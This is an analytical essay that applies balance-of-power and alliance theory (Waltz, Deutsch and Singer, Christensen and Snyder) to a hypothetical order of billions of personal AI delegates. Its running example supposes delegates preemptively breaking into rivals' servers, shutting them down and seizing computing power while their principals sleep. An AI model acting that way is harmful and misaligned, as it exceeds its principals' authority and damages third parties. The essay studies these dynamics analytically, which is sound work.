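# Balance of power, alliances and chain-ganging among many AI agents

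## What alliances, poles and personal AI delegates are

A balance of power is a distribution of strength, or a pattern of alignment, in which no actor or coalition can dominate the rest. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why states, which have no government above them, sometimes keep the peace for decades and sometimes pull one another into general war. Some people who build AI now want to rely on the same mechanism, arguing that if everyone has a capable AI agent, the agents will keep one another in check. Whether this would work depends partly on questions that scholars have long disputed about states, such as whether an order with many powers is more stable than one with two.

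### A first strike

A delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person, its principal. Suppose A, B, C and D are delegates, and A and B act for the owners of rival businesses. For a week, A has watched B rent extra computing power and probe the servers that A's principal depends on. A concludes that B will break in tonight, so it breaks into B's servers first and shuts them down. A's allies, C and D, must decide at once whether to fight. This problem is old, and the vocabulary for it comes from the study of states.

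No court or police force stands above the four. This condition is anarchy, an order in which no higher authority can enforce agreements among the members. The word does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. But the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the lack of a sovereign above states permits wars and makes it hard for states that are content with what they have to reach goals they know they share.

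Perhaps B never planned to attack, and rented the computing power only because A had done so a month before. This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe. In one of Jervis's examples, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size threatened every other country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

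A's attack is preemption, which means striking first because an attack seems imminent. The temptation to preempt depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier, or which one the actors believe is easier. Waiting is dangerous for A if one surprise break-in can destroy it, but an agent that can recover from a first attack has time to find out what B intends. Jervis held that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. He also thought the dilemma was less severe for states than for individuals, because a state is usually harder to destroy than a person is to kill.

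A pole is an actor strong enough that the others must plan around it. A bipolar system has two poles, and a multipolar system has three or more. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) summarises Kenneth Waltz's theory, in which world politics is always anarchic but the number of poles varies. Among billions of delegates, none of our four would count as a pole, though a lasting coalition of a hundred million might.

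If A looks like the most dangerous agent, C may side against it, which is called balancing, or with it, which is called bandwagoning. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes a tension between two fears that allies have. One is entrapment, or being dragged into an ally's conflict, and the other is abandonment, or being deserted when in need. Christensen and Jack Snyder describe two ways alliances go wrong among many powers. In chain-ganging, members follow an ally into war because its defeat would endanger them too. In buck-passing, each member leaves the work of stopping a common threat to others.

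### What the allies promised

A standard definition of an alliance is a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily in the face of potential or actual conflict. This definition appears in QoG's *Member of an Alliance*, a codebook entry from a Swedish data institute, and comes from ATOP, a database of alliance treaties since 1815. Many of these treaties contain no promise to fight, and some commit members only to consult each other or not to attack each other. According to *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026), only about 35% of the alliances in ATOP include a pledge of defence, while 16% include a pledge of neutrality and just over 10% are offensive pacts.

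Whether C and D must join a war that A began depends on what they promised. A defensive pledge applies only if someone attacks the ally, while an unconditional pledge applies however the war began. If C made a defensive pledge and D an unconditional one, D has to fight, but C owes A nothing, at least until B hits back and A starts to present itself as the victim.

States have signed both kinds. Germany and Austria-Hungary promised to help each other with their whole strength if Russia attacked either of them, according to the treaty text in German History in Documents and Images' *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*. In the 1939 Pact of Steel, Germany and Italy promised to support each other with all their forces in any war.

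The *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy (May 20, 1882)*, which added Italy to the earlier pair, is the treaty closest to A's situation. Its members had to fight in certain cases where an outside power attacked one of them "without direct provocation". Under Article IV, if an outside great power threatened a member and that member felt forced to make war first, the other two owed it only "benevolent neutrality", though each could join the war if it saw fit. An ally of A would have the same choice under those terms.

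Clauses like these do not sort well into "defensive" and "offensive". Brett Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* (2011) therefore classifies the military commitments of 1816 to 2000 by whether the allies wanted to deter an adversary from changing the status quo or compel it to accept a change, and by whether the treaty named a specific trigger. Deterrent pledges that let an ally opt out form a separate category. The table below gives Benson's counts, and its last column applies his categories to A's strike.

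| Type of pledge | When the ally must fight | Example | Number, 1816–2000 | If A strikes B first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional deterrent | An adversary attacks the member | Germany and Austria-Hungary, 1879 | 139 (44%) | No duty |
| Unconditional deterrent | An adversary threatens the member, even if the member then strikes first | Britain and Poland, 1939 | 64 (20%) | Duty, if A was protecting what it had |
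| Probabilistic deterrent | The trigger occurs and the ally does not use its way out | United States and Taiwan, 1954 | 64 (20%) | At most a choice |
| Unconditional compellent | The member is at war, whatever the cause | Germany and Italy, 1939 | 33 (10%) | Duty |
| Conditional compellent | The target refuses a stated demand | Britain and France, 1832, over Dutch troops in Belgium | 19 (6%) | Duty only if B had refused such a demand |

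Unconditional deterrent pledges are awkward because, as Benson notes, perceptions of threat are subjective. In one such pledge, Britain and Poland promised to support each other even against an indirect threat from Germany, if the threatened party thought it vital to resist by force. ATOP's coders classified the treaty as "defensive", though it allowed a first strike. An ally that had made A such a pledge would have to judge quickly whether A really feared a break-in or just wanted B's customers.

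An alliance commitment can also be triggered before any attack. The Franco-Russian convention of the 1890s, as reprinted by W. W. Norton, contained ordinary defensive pledges and a clause that took effect as soon as any member of the Triple Alliance mobilised its forces. Several present-day arrangements are looser. The Lieber Institute at West Point observes that none of five defence arrangements in the Indo-Pacific obliges partners to defend each other militarily. The partners promise to "act" but do not specify how.

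Even the most firmly worded treaty did not guarantee that its members would act as promised. The Pact of Steel applied to a war of aggression that a member had started. nsdoku's *Mussolini-Hitler Alliance/"Steel Pact"* recounts that eight days after signing it, Mussolini told Hitler that Italy was not ready for war. Italy sat out the invasion of Poland in September 1939 and entered the war only in June 1940, and under anarchy Germany had no court in which to enforce the pact.

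### An agent for everyone

Meta, one of the largest AI companies, backs the idea that each person should have a capable AI delegate. In the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone "an exceptionally capable personal agent" that works around the clock for that person's goals, with free versions for billions of people. He calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He also argues that almost no system would be safe from someone who alone had superhuman skill in computer security, whereas if everyone had that skill, people would use it to harden their systems.

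He applies the same approach to the danger from AI itself. Instead of one superintelligence, he wants as many people and businesses as possible to have different agents, which "check and compete with each other". He takes alignment to mean that an agent shares the goals and values of its user, not those of the company that built it.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining were cheap. In Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, AI agents make it cheap. When a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents band together "in a nanosecond" and name a collective price. Krier calls such groupings "flash coalitions". Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, likewise imagines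 agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Krier discusses pledges of mutual defence between agents. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, comes closer. He expects AIs to form coalitions against any AI that threatens to dominate, which is balancing in the sense above. There is very little writing specifically on alliances among personal delegates, so most claims about them rely on inference from states, formal models or smaller groups of agents.

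That inference needs a definite scenario, and this one rests on three assumptions:

- There are billions of delegates, roughly one for each person.
- No central enforcer stands above them to make them keep agreements or to punish attacks.
- Delegates are free to form coalitions and to leave them.

The first assumption is Meta's stated ambition, and the last is close to Krier's picture. Neither Zuckerberg nor Krier assumes that there is no enforcer. Zuckerberg wants law enforcement and the military to have more computing power than the people they guard against, and the superintelligent lawyers he describes argue before a court. Krier calls the enforcement of contracts "a non-negotiable role for the state". The scenario is therefore a limiting case that neither man recommends. It is still useful because Zuckerberg rests so much of his case for safety on balance, and we can see how much safety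 balance provides by itself only if there is no enforcer.

Even if every person had one delegate, some people would have much stronger delegates than others, because Meta plans to auction extra computing power to those who want to pay for it.

### How delegates differ from states

The most obvious difference between states and personal AI delegates is how many there could be. The world has about 200 states, and only a handful have been great powers at any one time. A group of n members contains n(n−1)/2 pairs that might ally or quarrel, which is 19,900 pairs for 200 states and about 32 quintillion for eight billion delegates.

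Delegates could also form and dissolve a coalition in less time than a diplomat takes to read a cable. The members of the Triple Alliance, by contrast, agreed to consult "in ample time" before a war and renewed their treaty every five years. Krier's nanosecond is an exaggeration, because light travels only about 30 centimetres in that time. A message between machines takes microseconds inside a data centre and tens of milliseconds across an ocean.

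Software, unlike a state, can duplicate itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can easily copy a trained system and so spread the cost of training over millions of instances. A delegate with enough hardware might run a thousand copies of itself. Assuming one delegate per person therefore fixes the number of principals, but not the number of programs running on behalf of each.

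Many of those programs would be closely related. Krier expects a varied population of agents, many of which "may descend from a few common foundational ancestors". A, B, C and D could all be the same underlying model with different instructions and memories. Rival governments have never shared a mind in this way, even when they thought alike. Hammond and colleagues list this sameness, and the correlated failures that can come with it, among the risks of systems with many agents. Zuckerberg would like several leading laboratories to build models with different values.

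Delegates would also depend on shared hardware. Unlike a state, which has its own territory, a personal agent will usually run on machines that belong to someone else, and A and B may well rent space in the same building. Zuckerberg expects computing power to remain finite however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one purpose will mean giving up another.

Finally, a delegate answers to one principal, whereas a government answers to many people or a few. In Krier's account, the agent is its user's advocate within the limits of the law and the provider's terms, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another agent. The user may be asleep when A attacks B and not learn of the war until morning. Even perfect loyalty would not rule out the war because, as Hammond and colleagues stress, aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests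 diverge.

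## Whether two great powers or many make for a more stable order

Two articles published within months of each other in 1964 disagreed about whether an order with many great powers is more stable than one with two. The political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that it is, which was the usual view at the time, and Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite. Zuckerberg's hope that a great variety of agents will keep one another in check is much closer to Deutsch and Singer's position, so it matters which parts of their argument still hold when there are eight billion actors instead of five or six.

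### What "stable" means

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, defined a system's stability as the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, that no nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that no large-scale war occurs. They defined a single nation's stability as the probability that it stays independent and keeps its territory without much risk of having to fight for survival.

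These conditions do not always go together. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others. The partitions preserved the balance among the three but eliminated a member of the system.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz defines a system as stable as long as it remains anarchic and the number of great powers does not change much. The definition does not depend on peace or on small states. By this measure, the European order of several powers was very stable, since it lasted about three centuries and survived several general wars, while the bipolar order that followed lasted less than fifty years. Waltz acknowledged in 1993 that he had sometimes conflated peace with durability, and that the bipolar world had been more peaceful but less durable.

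Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, sets durability aside and counts only "central wars", in which most of the great powers fight and at least one might not survive. For people with AI delegates, domination and large wars are probably the most worrying outcomes. A delegate's survival matters less than a state's, because a principal can restore a deleted agent from a backup, although the backup will not recover what the attacker stole.

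### Waltz's case for two

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, reasoned from the Cold War, which by then had produced crises over Berlin and Cuba but no open war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thought the crises helped prevent war. With only two world powers, neither could leave any part of the world to others, so each resisted the other's moves early, while the stakes were still fairly small. The two were also so much more powerful than any other state that even China's turn to communism did not upset the balance between them.

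The more general version, from 1979, starts with who is responsible for dealing with a threat. With two great powers, each knows where the main danger comes from and that nobody else will deal with it. If one of five great powers is becoming dangerous, it threatens the other four, and each of them can hope that the rest will act.

Two powers also have less to misjudge, because each has to estimate the strength of only one rival, while a power in a system of five has to estimate four and guess who would fight alongside whom. Five powers can divide into two opposing camps in 15 different ways, even if none stays neutral. Waltz (2000) still argued after the Cold War that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies with the number of states, and that it is hard to judge how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together.

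Waltz therefore preferred a system in which the great powers rely on their own strength. A power can predict what its own forces will add more reliably than what an ally will do, because the ally may change its mind. When France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, the United States did not have to rethink its whole security policy. Superpowers that could do without their allies could also restrain them. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) gives the example of 1956, when the United States reined in Britain and France after they had seized the Suez Canal.

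Waltz admitted that two rivals who watch each other constantly will tend to overreact. He considered this the lesser evil, because overreaction wastes money on arms and at worst leads to a limited war, whereas miscalculation among many powers can let a threat grow until only a general war will stop it. That ranking made sense for superpowers that could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, but it makes much less sense for delegates that a surprise break-in can destroy. A may well have been overreacting when it shut down B's servers because B seemed about to attack, and the shutdown was enough to start a war.

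John Mearsheimer, who warned in 1990 that we would soon miss the Cold War, made a later version of the case for two powers in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He kept Waltz's point about miscalculation and added two more. With more powers, there are more pairs that could fight. Strength is also more often unequal among several states than between two, so a strong state can find a weak victim, or two states can gang up on a third. Mearsheimer then distinguished balanced multipolarity, in which no power is close to dominating the rest, from unbalanced multipolarity, in which one power is. He considered the unbalanced kind the most dangerous arrangement, because the leading power is tempted to try for supremacy and the others are frightened enough to take risks to stop it.

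If each pair of powers had a 1% chance of going to war in a given year, independently of the others, a system of two powers would have a 1% chance of war, and a system of five, which contains ten pairs, would have nearly a 10% chance. The five would be as peaceful as the two only if the chance for each pair fell to about 0.1%. Deutsch and Singer, in effect, argue that the chance does fall substantially.

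### Deutsch and Singer's case for many

Mearsheimer counted the n(n−1)/2 pairs among n actors as possible wars, but Deutsch and Singer saw them as opportunities for the actors to deal with one another. In a bipolar world, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. Among many powers, opponents on one issue are often allies on the next, and needing each other's help later makes it harder for them to hate each other.

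Wayman illustrates this with Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but had a reason to get along because both were hostile to Israel. A system of many powers also has countries in the middle, which can mediate or at least host talks. In 1968 France offered Paris as neutral ground for talks between the United States and North Vietnam, and both accepted.

Wayman also points out that cross-cutting ties can worsen conflict. A party that feels threatened on one issue may stir up trouble on another to split the coalition against it. For example, the Soviet Union, whose style of communism had little appeal in the Arab world, won favour with militant Arabs by arming them against Israel.

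Deutsch and Singer's other argument is about attention. An actor that divides its attention evenly among the other n−1 actors gives each a share of 1/(n−1). The last column of this table shows that share as time, assuming the actor does nothing else all day.

| Actors | Pairs | Attention for each rival | Time for each rival per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 24 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 6 hours |
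| 8 billion | About 32 quintillion | About 0.0000000125% | About 11 microseconds |

Deutsch and Singer supposed that a nation has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before doing anything that tends towards armed conflict. If that minimum were, say, a tenth, a nation that divided its attention evenly among the others could not get into a conflict with any of them once the system had more than 11 members.

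They were thinking in particular of arms races, which the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson had modelled mathematically. In a simple version of Richardson's model, x and y are the arms of two rivals. Each adds arms in proportion to what the other has, at a rate k, and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own, at a rate a:

dx/dt = ky − ax

dy/dt = kx − ay

If k is larger than a, both stockpiles keep growing. One way to model divided attention is to replace k with k/(n−1), where n is the number of powers. If k is 0.3 and a is 0.1 per year, two powers on their own will race. In a system of five, a race between two members dies down because 0.3 divided by 4 is 0.075, less than 0.1.

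Divided attention can stop an arms race between two members only if the other three stay out of it. If all five arm at once, each reacts a quarter as strongly to each rival but has four rivals to react to, so its total reaction is back to 0.3 and the race continues as it would if there were only two members.

Deutsch and Singer's case depends heavily on the assumption that war requires a threshold level of attention, as a similar calculation shows. Suppose two powers that give each other their full attention have a chance p of going to war in a given year, and that this chance falls in proportion to attention. Among n powers, the chance for each pair is p/(n−1), and multiplying by the number of pairs gives np/2 expected wars. Five powers would have two and a half times as many wars as two, and each nation would be at war just as often as before. The expected number of wars goes down only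 if the chance of war drops faster than attention does, as it would if there were a threshold.

They also expected even a well-run multipolar balance of power to destroy itself in the long run, and pointed to the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. But they claimed that a tight bipolar system is much less stable, in both the short and the long run. They set aside any radical change in the number or effectiveness of weapons, which is a major omission if the weapons are software written by AI agents.

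### Mixed systems

Waltz answered the attention argument by saying that a power with many rivals to watch will misjudge some of them. Rosecrance (1966), in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, thought each side was partly right. Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, lists the advantages and disadvantages Rosecrance saw in each system. Under bipolarity, there are many crises, every dealing between states becomes political, and the two rivals are so eager to expand that they will go to the brink of war, with no prospect of détente. Under multipolarity, there are fewer arms races and less obsession with any one enemy. But there are more conflicts, it is harder to predict who will win them, and it is often unclear how the result affects the overall balance. Rosecrance considered the frequent crises a disadvantage of bipolarity, although Waltz had found them reassuring.

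Rosecrance proposed a "bi-multipolar" system as a compromise. The two strongest states would limit conflicts among the others, and the others would mediate between the two and act as a buffer. He expected this to contain conflict rather than end it. For AI delegates, the equivalent would be two very strong coalitions that police smaller quarrels, with billions of unaligned delegates between them. This would work only if the two coalitions preferred policing the unaligned delegates to recruiting them.

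Wayman reconciles the two sides differently, by separating the distribution of strength from the pattern of alignment. Europe after the First World War had several strong powers and loose alignments. During the Second World War it still had several strong powers, but nearly all had joined one of two camps. In the early 1950s there were two superpowers and two tight camps. By the early 1970s there were still two superpowers, but the camps had loosened.

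Wayman argues that when strength is concentrated in two powers, wars stay small because neither power needs its allies enough to join their wars. When alignments divide into two camps, however, wars become more frequent because mediators and cross-cutting ties disappear. On this account, Waltz was mostly right about strength, and Deutsch and Singer were mostly right about alignment. Wayman's data fit the account well for the twentieth century but only partly for the nineteenth.

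In an order of delegates, strength would be spread over billions of agents that all needed allies, and fast communication could easily lead them to line up in two camps within an afternoon. Wayman's theory predicts frequent, large wars when power is dispersed but alliances are split into two camps.

### Three powers

A system of three powers is the smallest multipolar system, and scholars disagree about it more sharply than about a system of any other size. The optimistic argument, which Motin attributes to the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, assumes that the three are roughly equal in strength. If one conquered another, the third would be unable to match the conqueror, so it has to help the victim. Each power can foresee this, so none attacks. Motin also reports an argument by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose that three powers are more stable than two, because a bipolar system has no third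 power to support one that starts to weaken.

Motin takes the opposite view. Three powers form three pairs, while two form only one. If any two ally, the third has no one left to ally with, so even cooperation between two of them looks like a mortal threat to the third. With five or six powers, uncertainty about who would join whom may at least make leaders cautious, but with three there is very little such uncertainty. Motin concludes that a system of three powers has the tension of a bipolar system and more possible conflicts, without the choice of partners that a larger system offers.

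He also expects the two weaker powers to ally against the strongest, and gives an example in which the three powers have nine, six and three points of strength. If the weakest power helps the strongest to defeat the middle one, it ends up with five points and its partner with thirteen. If it instead joins the middle power and they defeat the strongest, it does slightly better, with six points against twelve. He assumes that the two weaker powers would win, although their combined nine points only equal those of their opponent.

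In both arguments, the third power decides the outcome. Wagner expects it to join the victim, because it would be the next target. Motin is pessimistic because it might join the attacker for a share of the spoils, or be too slow to do anything. Theory alone does not settle which is more likely, and the historical evidence is thin. Motin finds no tripolar system in modern times, so the evidence comes from the Hellenistic kingdoms of the third century BC and two periods of early Chinese history.

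He predicts that when one of three powers begins to collapse, each of the other two has a strong incentive to seize its resources first. This seems likely to apply more strongly to AI agents than to states. Conquered territory can take years to become useful, but a coalition of agents that captured a rival's computing power could use it almost immediately, so the advantage of seizing it first would be greater.

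### From a handful of powers to eight billion

All these theories were made for systems with a few great powers. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper on American foreign policy, describes a common rule of thumb that a system is bipolar if two states together hold half of its power resources, and multipolar if three or more do. In a system of eight billion equal delegates, it would take four billion to reach half. The paper mentions the term "nonpolarity" for this condition, in which power is so diffuse that talking about great powers is meaningless. It also says that there is no clear historical example, and that some actors would probably still be strong enough to count as poles within a region.

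Equality might not last long either. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on advanced AI, assumes that any artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad abilities) will improve itself if it can. If some delegates improved themselves faster than others, or if their owners bought much more computing power, the order would start to look like Mearsheimer's unbalanced multipolarity.

Deutsch and Singer's attention argument is weaker here than it first appears, because delegates have no reason to divide their attention evenly. A's owner competes with perhaps a few dozen firms, and A would watch those. If delegates did divide their attention evenly, they would never fight, since eleven microseconds a day per delegate is far below any plausible minimum.

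A delegate's attention is also limited differently from a foreign ministry's. A ministry absorbed in one crisis neglects others, whereas A could assign fifty copies of itself to B and carry on with everything else if it had enough hardware. Hardware does set a limit. To watch every other delegate for one second a day, A would need about 93,000 copies running around the clock, and if all eight billion delegates did the same, they would need about 740 trillion. A coalition could instead share the findings of a single set of 93,000 watchers. Its members would then have far more attention to spare than a delegate on its own, so the restraint that Deutsch and Singer expected would be weakest in the groups able to do the most damage.

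Cross-cutting ties carry over better to AI agents. Krier pictures agents banding together to settle a single issue, so two delegates might oppose each other over a factory's emissions in the morning and join in a bulk purchase by the afternoon. But these ties restrain a delegate only if losing a partner would harm it. France could not easily replace Britain as a partner, whereas a delegate with billions of potential partners might replace a lost one within seconds, and would then have less reason to forgive.

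Waltz's argument about uncertainty assumes that every pair of powers matters. This is nearly true of five great powers but false of eight billion delegates, since a delegate doesn't need to know the strength of a retired teacher's delegate on another continent. If each delegate had serious dealings with 150 others, about 600 billion pairs would matter, or roughly one in 53 million of the total. If each of those pairs had a one-in-a-billion chance of fighting in a given year, there would be about 600 fights a year. An order this large could hardly avoid conflict altogether, so its stability would depend on how many conflicts stayed small.

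Waltz's other worry, that nobody can judge the strength of a coalition in advance, might shrink as the number of allies grows. Suppose a state has three equal allies, and each is 80% likely to come, whatever the others do. The state can expect 2.4 allies, with a standard deviation of about 29% of that figure. A delegate with a million allies on the same terms can expect 800,000, with a standard deviation of only 400, or 0.05%. But this assumes the allies decide independently. If all million run the same model and reason alike, either all come or none do. The standard deviation then rises to 50% of the expected number, so the delegate would know less about its own side than the state with three allies does. The correlated failures that Hammond and colleagues describe therefore matter for alliances as well as for accidents.

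Self-reliance is the part of Waltz's case that applies least well to AI agents. The superpowers could do without allies because each was about as strong as any force the rest of the world could bring against it. An ordinary delegate might face a coalition millions of times its size. It could rely on itself only if defence were so much easier than attack that size hardly mattered, and that depends much more on the state of computer security than on the number of poles. If defence is not that easy, delegates will need allies more than any great power ever did. Stopping a dangerous coalition will also be up to billions of agents, each of which can correctly reason that its own contribution will make almost no difference.

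## How alliances pull members into war or leave threats unopposed

Waltz thought that an order with many powers could fail in two opposite ways. Christensen and Snyder called these chain-ganging and buck-passing, and tried to work out when to expect each.

### How each error unfolds

Suppose A, C and D are allies of equal strength, and B leads a rival group as strong as the three combined. A attacks B without consulting its allies. C wanted peace, but if B's group destroys A, C and D will later have to face an enemy 1.5 times as strong as they are. C therefore joins the war, and D joins for the same reason.

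C could have warned A that it would stay out of any war A started, but A would not have believed it, because A knew that its own defeat would cripple C. Christensen and Snyder trace the problem to the rough equality of the allies, which makes each one's security depend on the others'. The member most willing to fight therefore decides for everyone. If each of five allies had an independent 5% chance of starting a war in a given year, and every war drew in all five, each would face about a 23% chance of war that year. Waltz's example was 1914. He thought Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war or be left alone in the middle of Europe.

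Buck-passing starts earlier, before anyone has attacked A, C or D. B's group begins to absorb small unaligned delegates one at a time. All three allies would be safer if someone stopped it, but whoever does so bears the burden while the others benefit without acting. Waiting can also look advantageous, since if C and B exhaust each other, A ends up stronger than either. So all three wait while B's group keeps taking delegates that never seem worth a war, until it is stronger than the three combined. Waltz found an example in the 1930s, when some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to the finish.

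The same simple calculation can produce both errors. Say that C loses an amount L if A falls, and that joining the war costs C an amount K. Let p be the chance that A falls if C stays out, and q the chance that it falls even with C's help. Joining is worthwhile for C if

(p − q)L > K

Suppose C loses L = 100 if A falls and K = 20 if it joins the war. If attack is easy, A might have a 90% chance of falling without C's help and a 50% chance with it, so joining saves C 40 on average, more than the 20 it loses by joining. If defence is easy, the chances might be 10% and 5%, so joining saves only 5 on average and C still loses 20. C has the same interests and treaty in both cases, and acts differently only because it has different beliefs about how easily A would fall.

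### What Waltz left open

Waltz was comparing systems, so he needed only to show that both errors counted against having many powers. Christensen and Snyder objected that his theory could not predict what a particular state would do, because a reader could derive both a policy and its opposite from it. They also found the theory hard to accept even on Waltz's own account, in which states learn from what the structure of the system rewards and punishes. It was hard to see how states could learn both to rush in and to hang back from the number of powers alone.

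They solved this by adding a variable from Jervis, the offence-defence balance. Barry Posen, a scholar of military doctrine, had already suggested the link in a single paragraph of a 1984 book. Christensen and Snyder turned it into a general prediction:

| | Leaders think defence has the advantage | Leaders think attack has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many powers | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
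| Two powers | Neither | Neither |

When there are many powers and attack looks easy, leaders expect to lose an ally unless they help it immediately and with full force, so they promise unconditional support and fight from the first day. Weak powers also launch surprise attacks to make up for their weakness, which creates more wars for their allies to join.

When there are many powers and defence looks easy, leaders think they can wait to help the victim of an attack. They expect the victim to hold out, perhaps even alone. They also expect the fighting to weaken the aggressor, even if it wins, making it less of a threat to bystanders who have kept their full strength.

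With only two great powers, beliefs about attack and defence should make little difference because, as Waltz argued, a superpower does not need its allies to survive and cannot rely on them to contain its rival. His claim that superpowers overreact to distant threats fits poorly with the idea that they can do without their allies. Christensen and Snyder think the logic of bipolarity favours limited intervention, in proportion to what is at stake. They attribute the Cold War's excesses to domestic politics and mistaken ideas.

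### Beliefs and geography

Christensen and Snyder's theory is about whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. They think these beliefs were nearly the opposite of the truth before both world wars, with leaders overrating attack in 1914 and defence in the late 1930s. They suggest that people make such mistakes by generalising from the last major war. They also suggest that armed forces that escape civilian control tend to favour offensive plans, while civilians who badly want to stay out of a war can put equally misplaced faith in defence.

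That last possibility is a problem for the theory, because a government that has already decided not to send an army has a motive to believe that its ally can manage alone. In that case, the reluctance causes the belief. Christensen and Snyder concede that some of the strategic arguments were rationalisations, but reply that leaders still had to make such arguments and that policy tended to follow their logic. This is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but I doubt it settles whether the belief or the reluctance came first.

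The theory also assumes what Christensen and Snyder call checkerboard geography, in which your neighbour is your enemy and your enemy's neighbour is your friend. A state on the far side of an aggressor can then help the victim only by attacking the aggressor from behind, and it will be reluctant to do so if it thinks attacks usually fail. According to Christensen and Snyder, the states that wanted to preserve the status quo in the 1930s had more faith in defence than the aggressors did. The aggressors were therefore willing to attack isolated victims, whose friends were unwilling to attack the aggressors in response.

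In the late 1880s, by contrast, Germany thought each of its opponents was too hard to conquer and attacked none of them. So a belief in strong defence is dangerous mainly if potential attackers don't share it.

### How firmly to promise

Allies have to decide how much to promise each other long before a war. Glenn Snyder analysed this choice with a model in which no state is aggressive, but none can be sure of the others' intentions. The model also assumes that the states are about equally strong and that war moves too fast for them to form an alliance after it has started. He considered that last assumption realistic from about 1870.

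If C promises A full support, A has less reason to desert C or look for another partner. But C is then more likely to be drawn into A's war, and A may become more stubborn or aggressive because it is sure of help. C also gives up some of its freedom to ally with others. If C hedges, it keeps that freedom, but A is more likely to abandon it.

The choice depends partly on which ally needs the other more. Before 1914, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, and it tightened that alliance by promising Russia more. It had more bargaining power with Britain, so it pressed Britain for a firmer promise.

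B also sees what C pledges to A. A vague pledge gives C more bargaining power over A, whereas a firm one gives it more over B. According to Snyder, C would like to restrain A without alienating it and, at the same time, deter B without provoking it. Mixed signals might achieve more of this than plain support or plain restraint, but they could also do worse than either, because A and B may both misread them.

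In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, applies the term to an ally that provokes its enemy to win concessions because it expects a protector to back it. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, distinguishes this from deliberate entrapment, in which an ally knows that its protector is unwilling to help and puts itself in danger of defeat to force the protector to act. Onea argues that the Ottoman Empire drew Britain into the Crimean War in this way.

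Some scholars doubt that entrapment happens often, and even recent cases are disputed. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) reports that some scholars thought Israel had dragged the United States into war with Iran in June 2025, while others argue that great powers have ways to avoid entrapment.

Emboldening an ally can also prevent a war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that an aggressor may leave a target alone if outside help makes the target more willing to fight back. A firm pledge from C is therefore useful if it makes A more willing to resist B, though it is dangerous if it encourages A to attack.

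### How allies restrain one another

The main reply to the fear of entrapment is that allies can hold each other back. *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014) argues that a state's allies can influence both the state and its challenger in ways that often lead to peace.

One way to avoid being pulled into an ally's war is a conditional pledge, such as C's promise to help A only if someone attacks A. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) found that the United States used conditional terms when it allied with states it thought might entrap it. Such a pledge works only if the ally that made it can tell who started the fight.

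The United States faced this difficulty in 1954, when it was deciding how far to protect the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan. The Nationalists also held small islands just off the mainland, including Quemoy, where skirmishes were common and blame was hard to assign. As Benson recounts, Washington promised to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, plus any other territory the two governments might later agree on. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called this "deterrence by uncertainty".

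The strategist Thomas Schelling objected that a visible loophole makes a threat less credible. Benson thinks Schelling overlooked the effect on the ally. The Nationalists might avoid provoking a war if they doubted that America would help them, and the chance of American help could still deter China from attacking.

Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, worked out when this kind of ambiguity makes sense. In their game, a challenger can make a demand of a protégé, which either gives in or resists. If it resists, its defender decides whether to support it. If the defender does, the challenger must fight or back down. Otherwise, the protégé has to give in and may then leave the alliance.

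In their numerical example, war is worth 1 to the defender. Abandoning the protégé is worth 2 if the protégé stays in the alliance and 0 if it leaves. Suppose the challenger is certain to fight, and let s be the chance that an abandoned protégé would leave. Abandonment is then worth 2(1 − s) on average. If s is above one half, this is less than 1 and the defender prefers war, so a firm pledge is credible and the challenger makes no demand.

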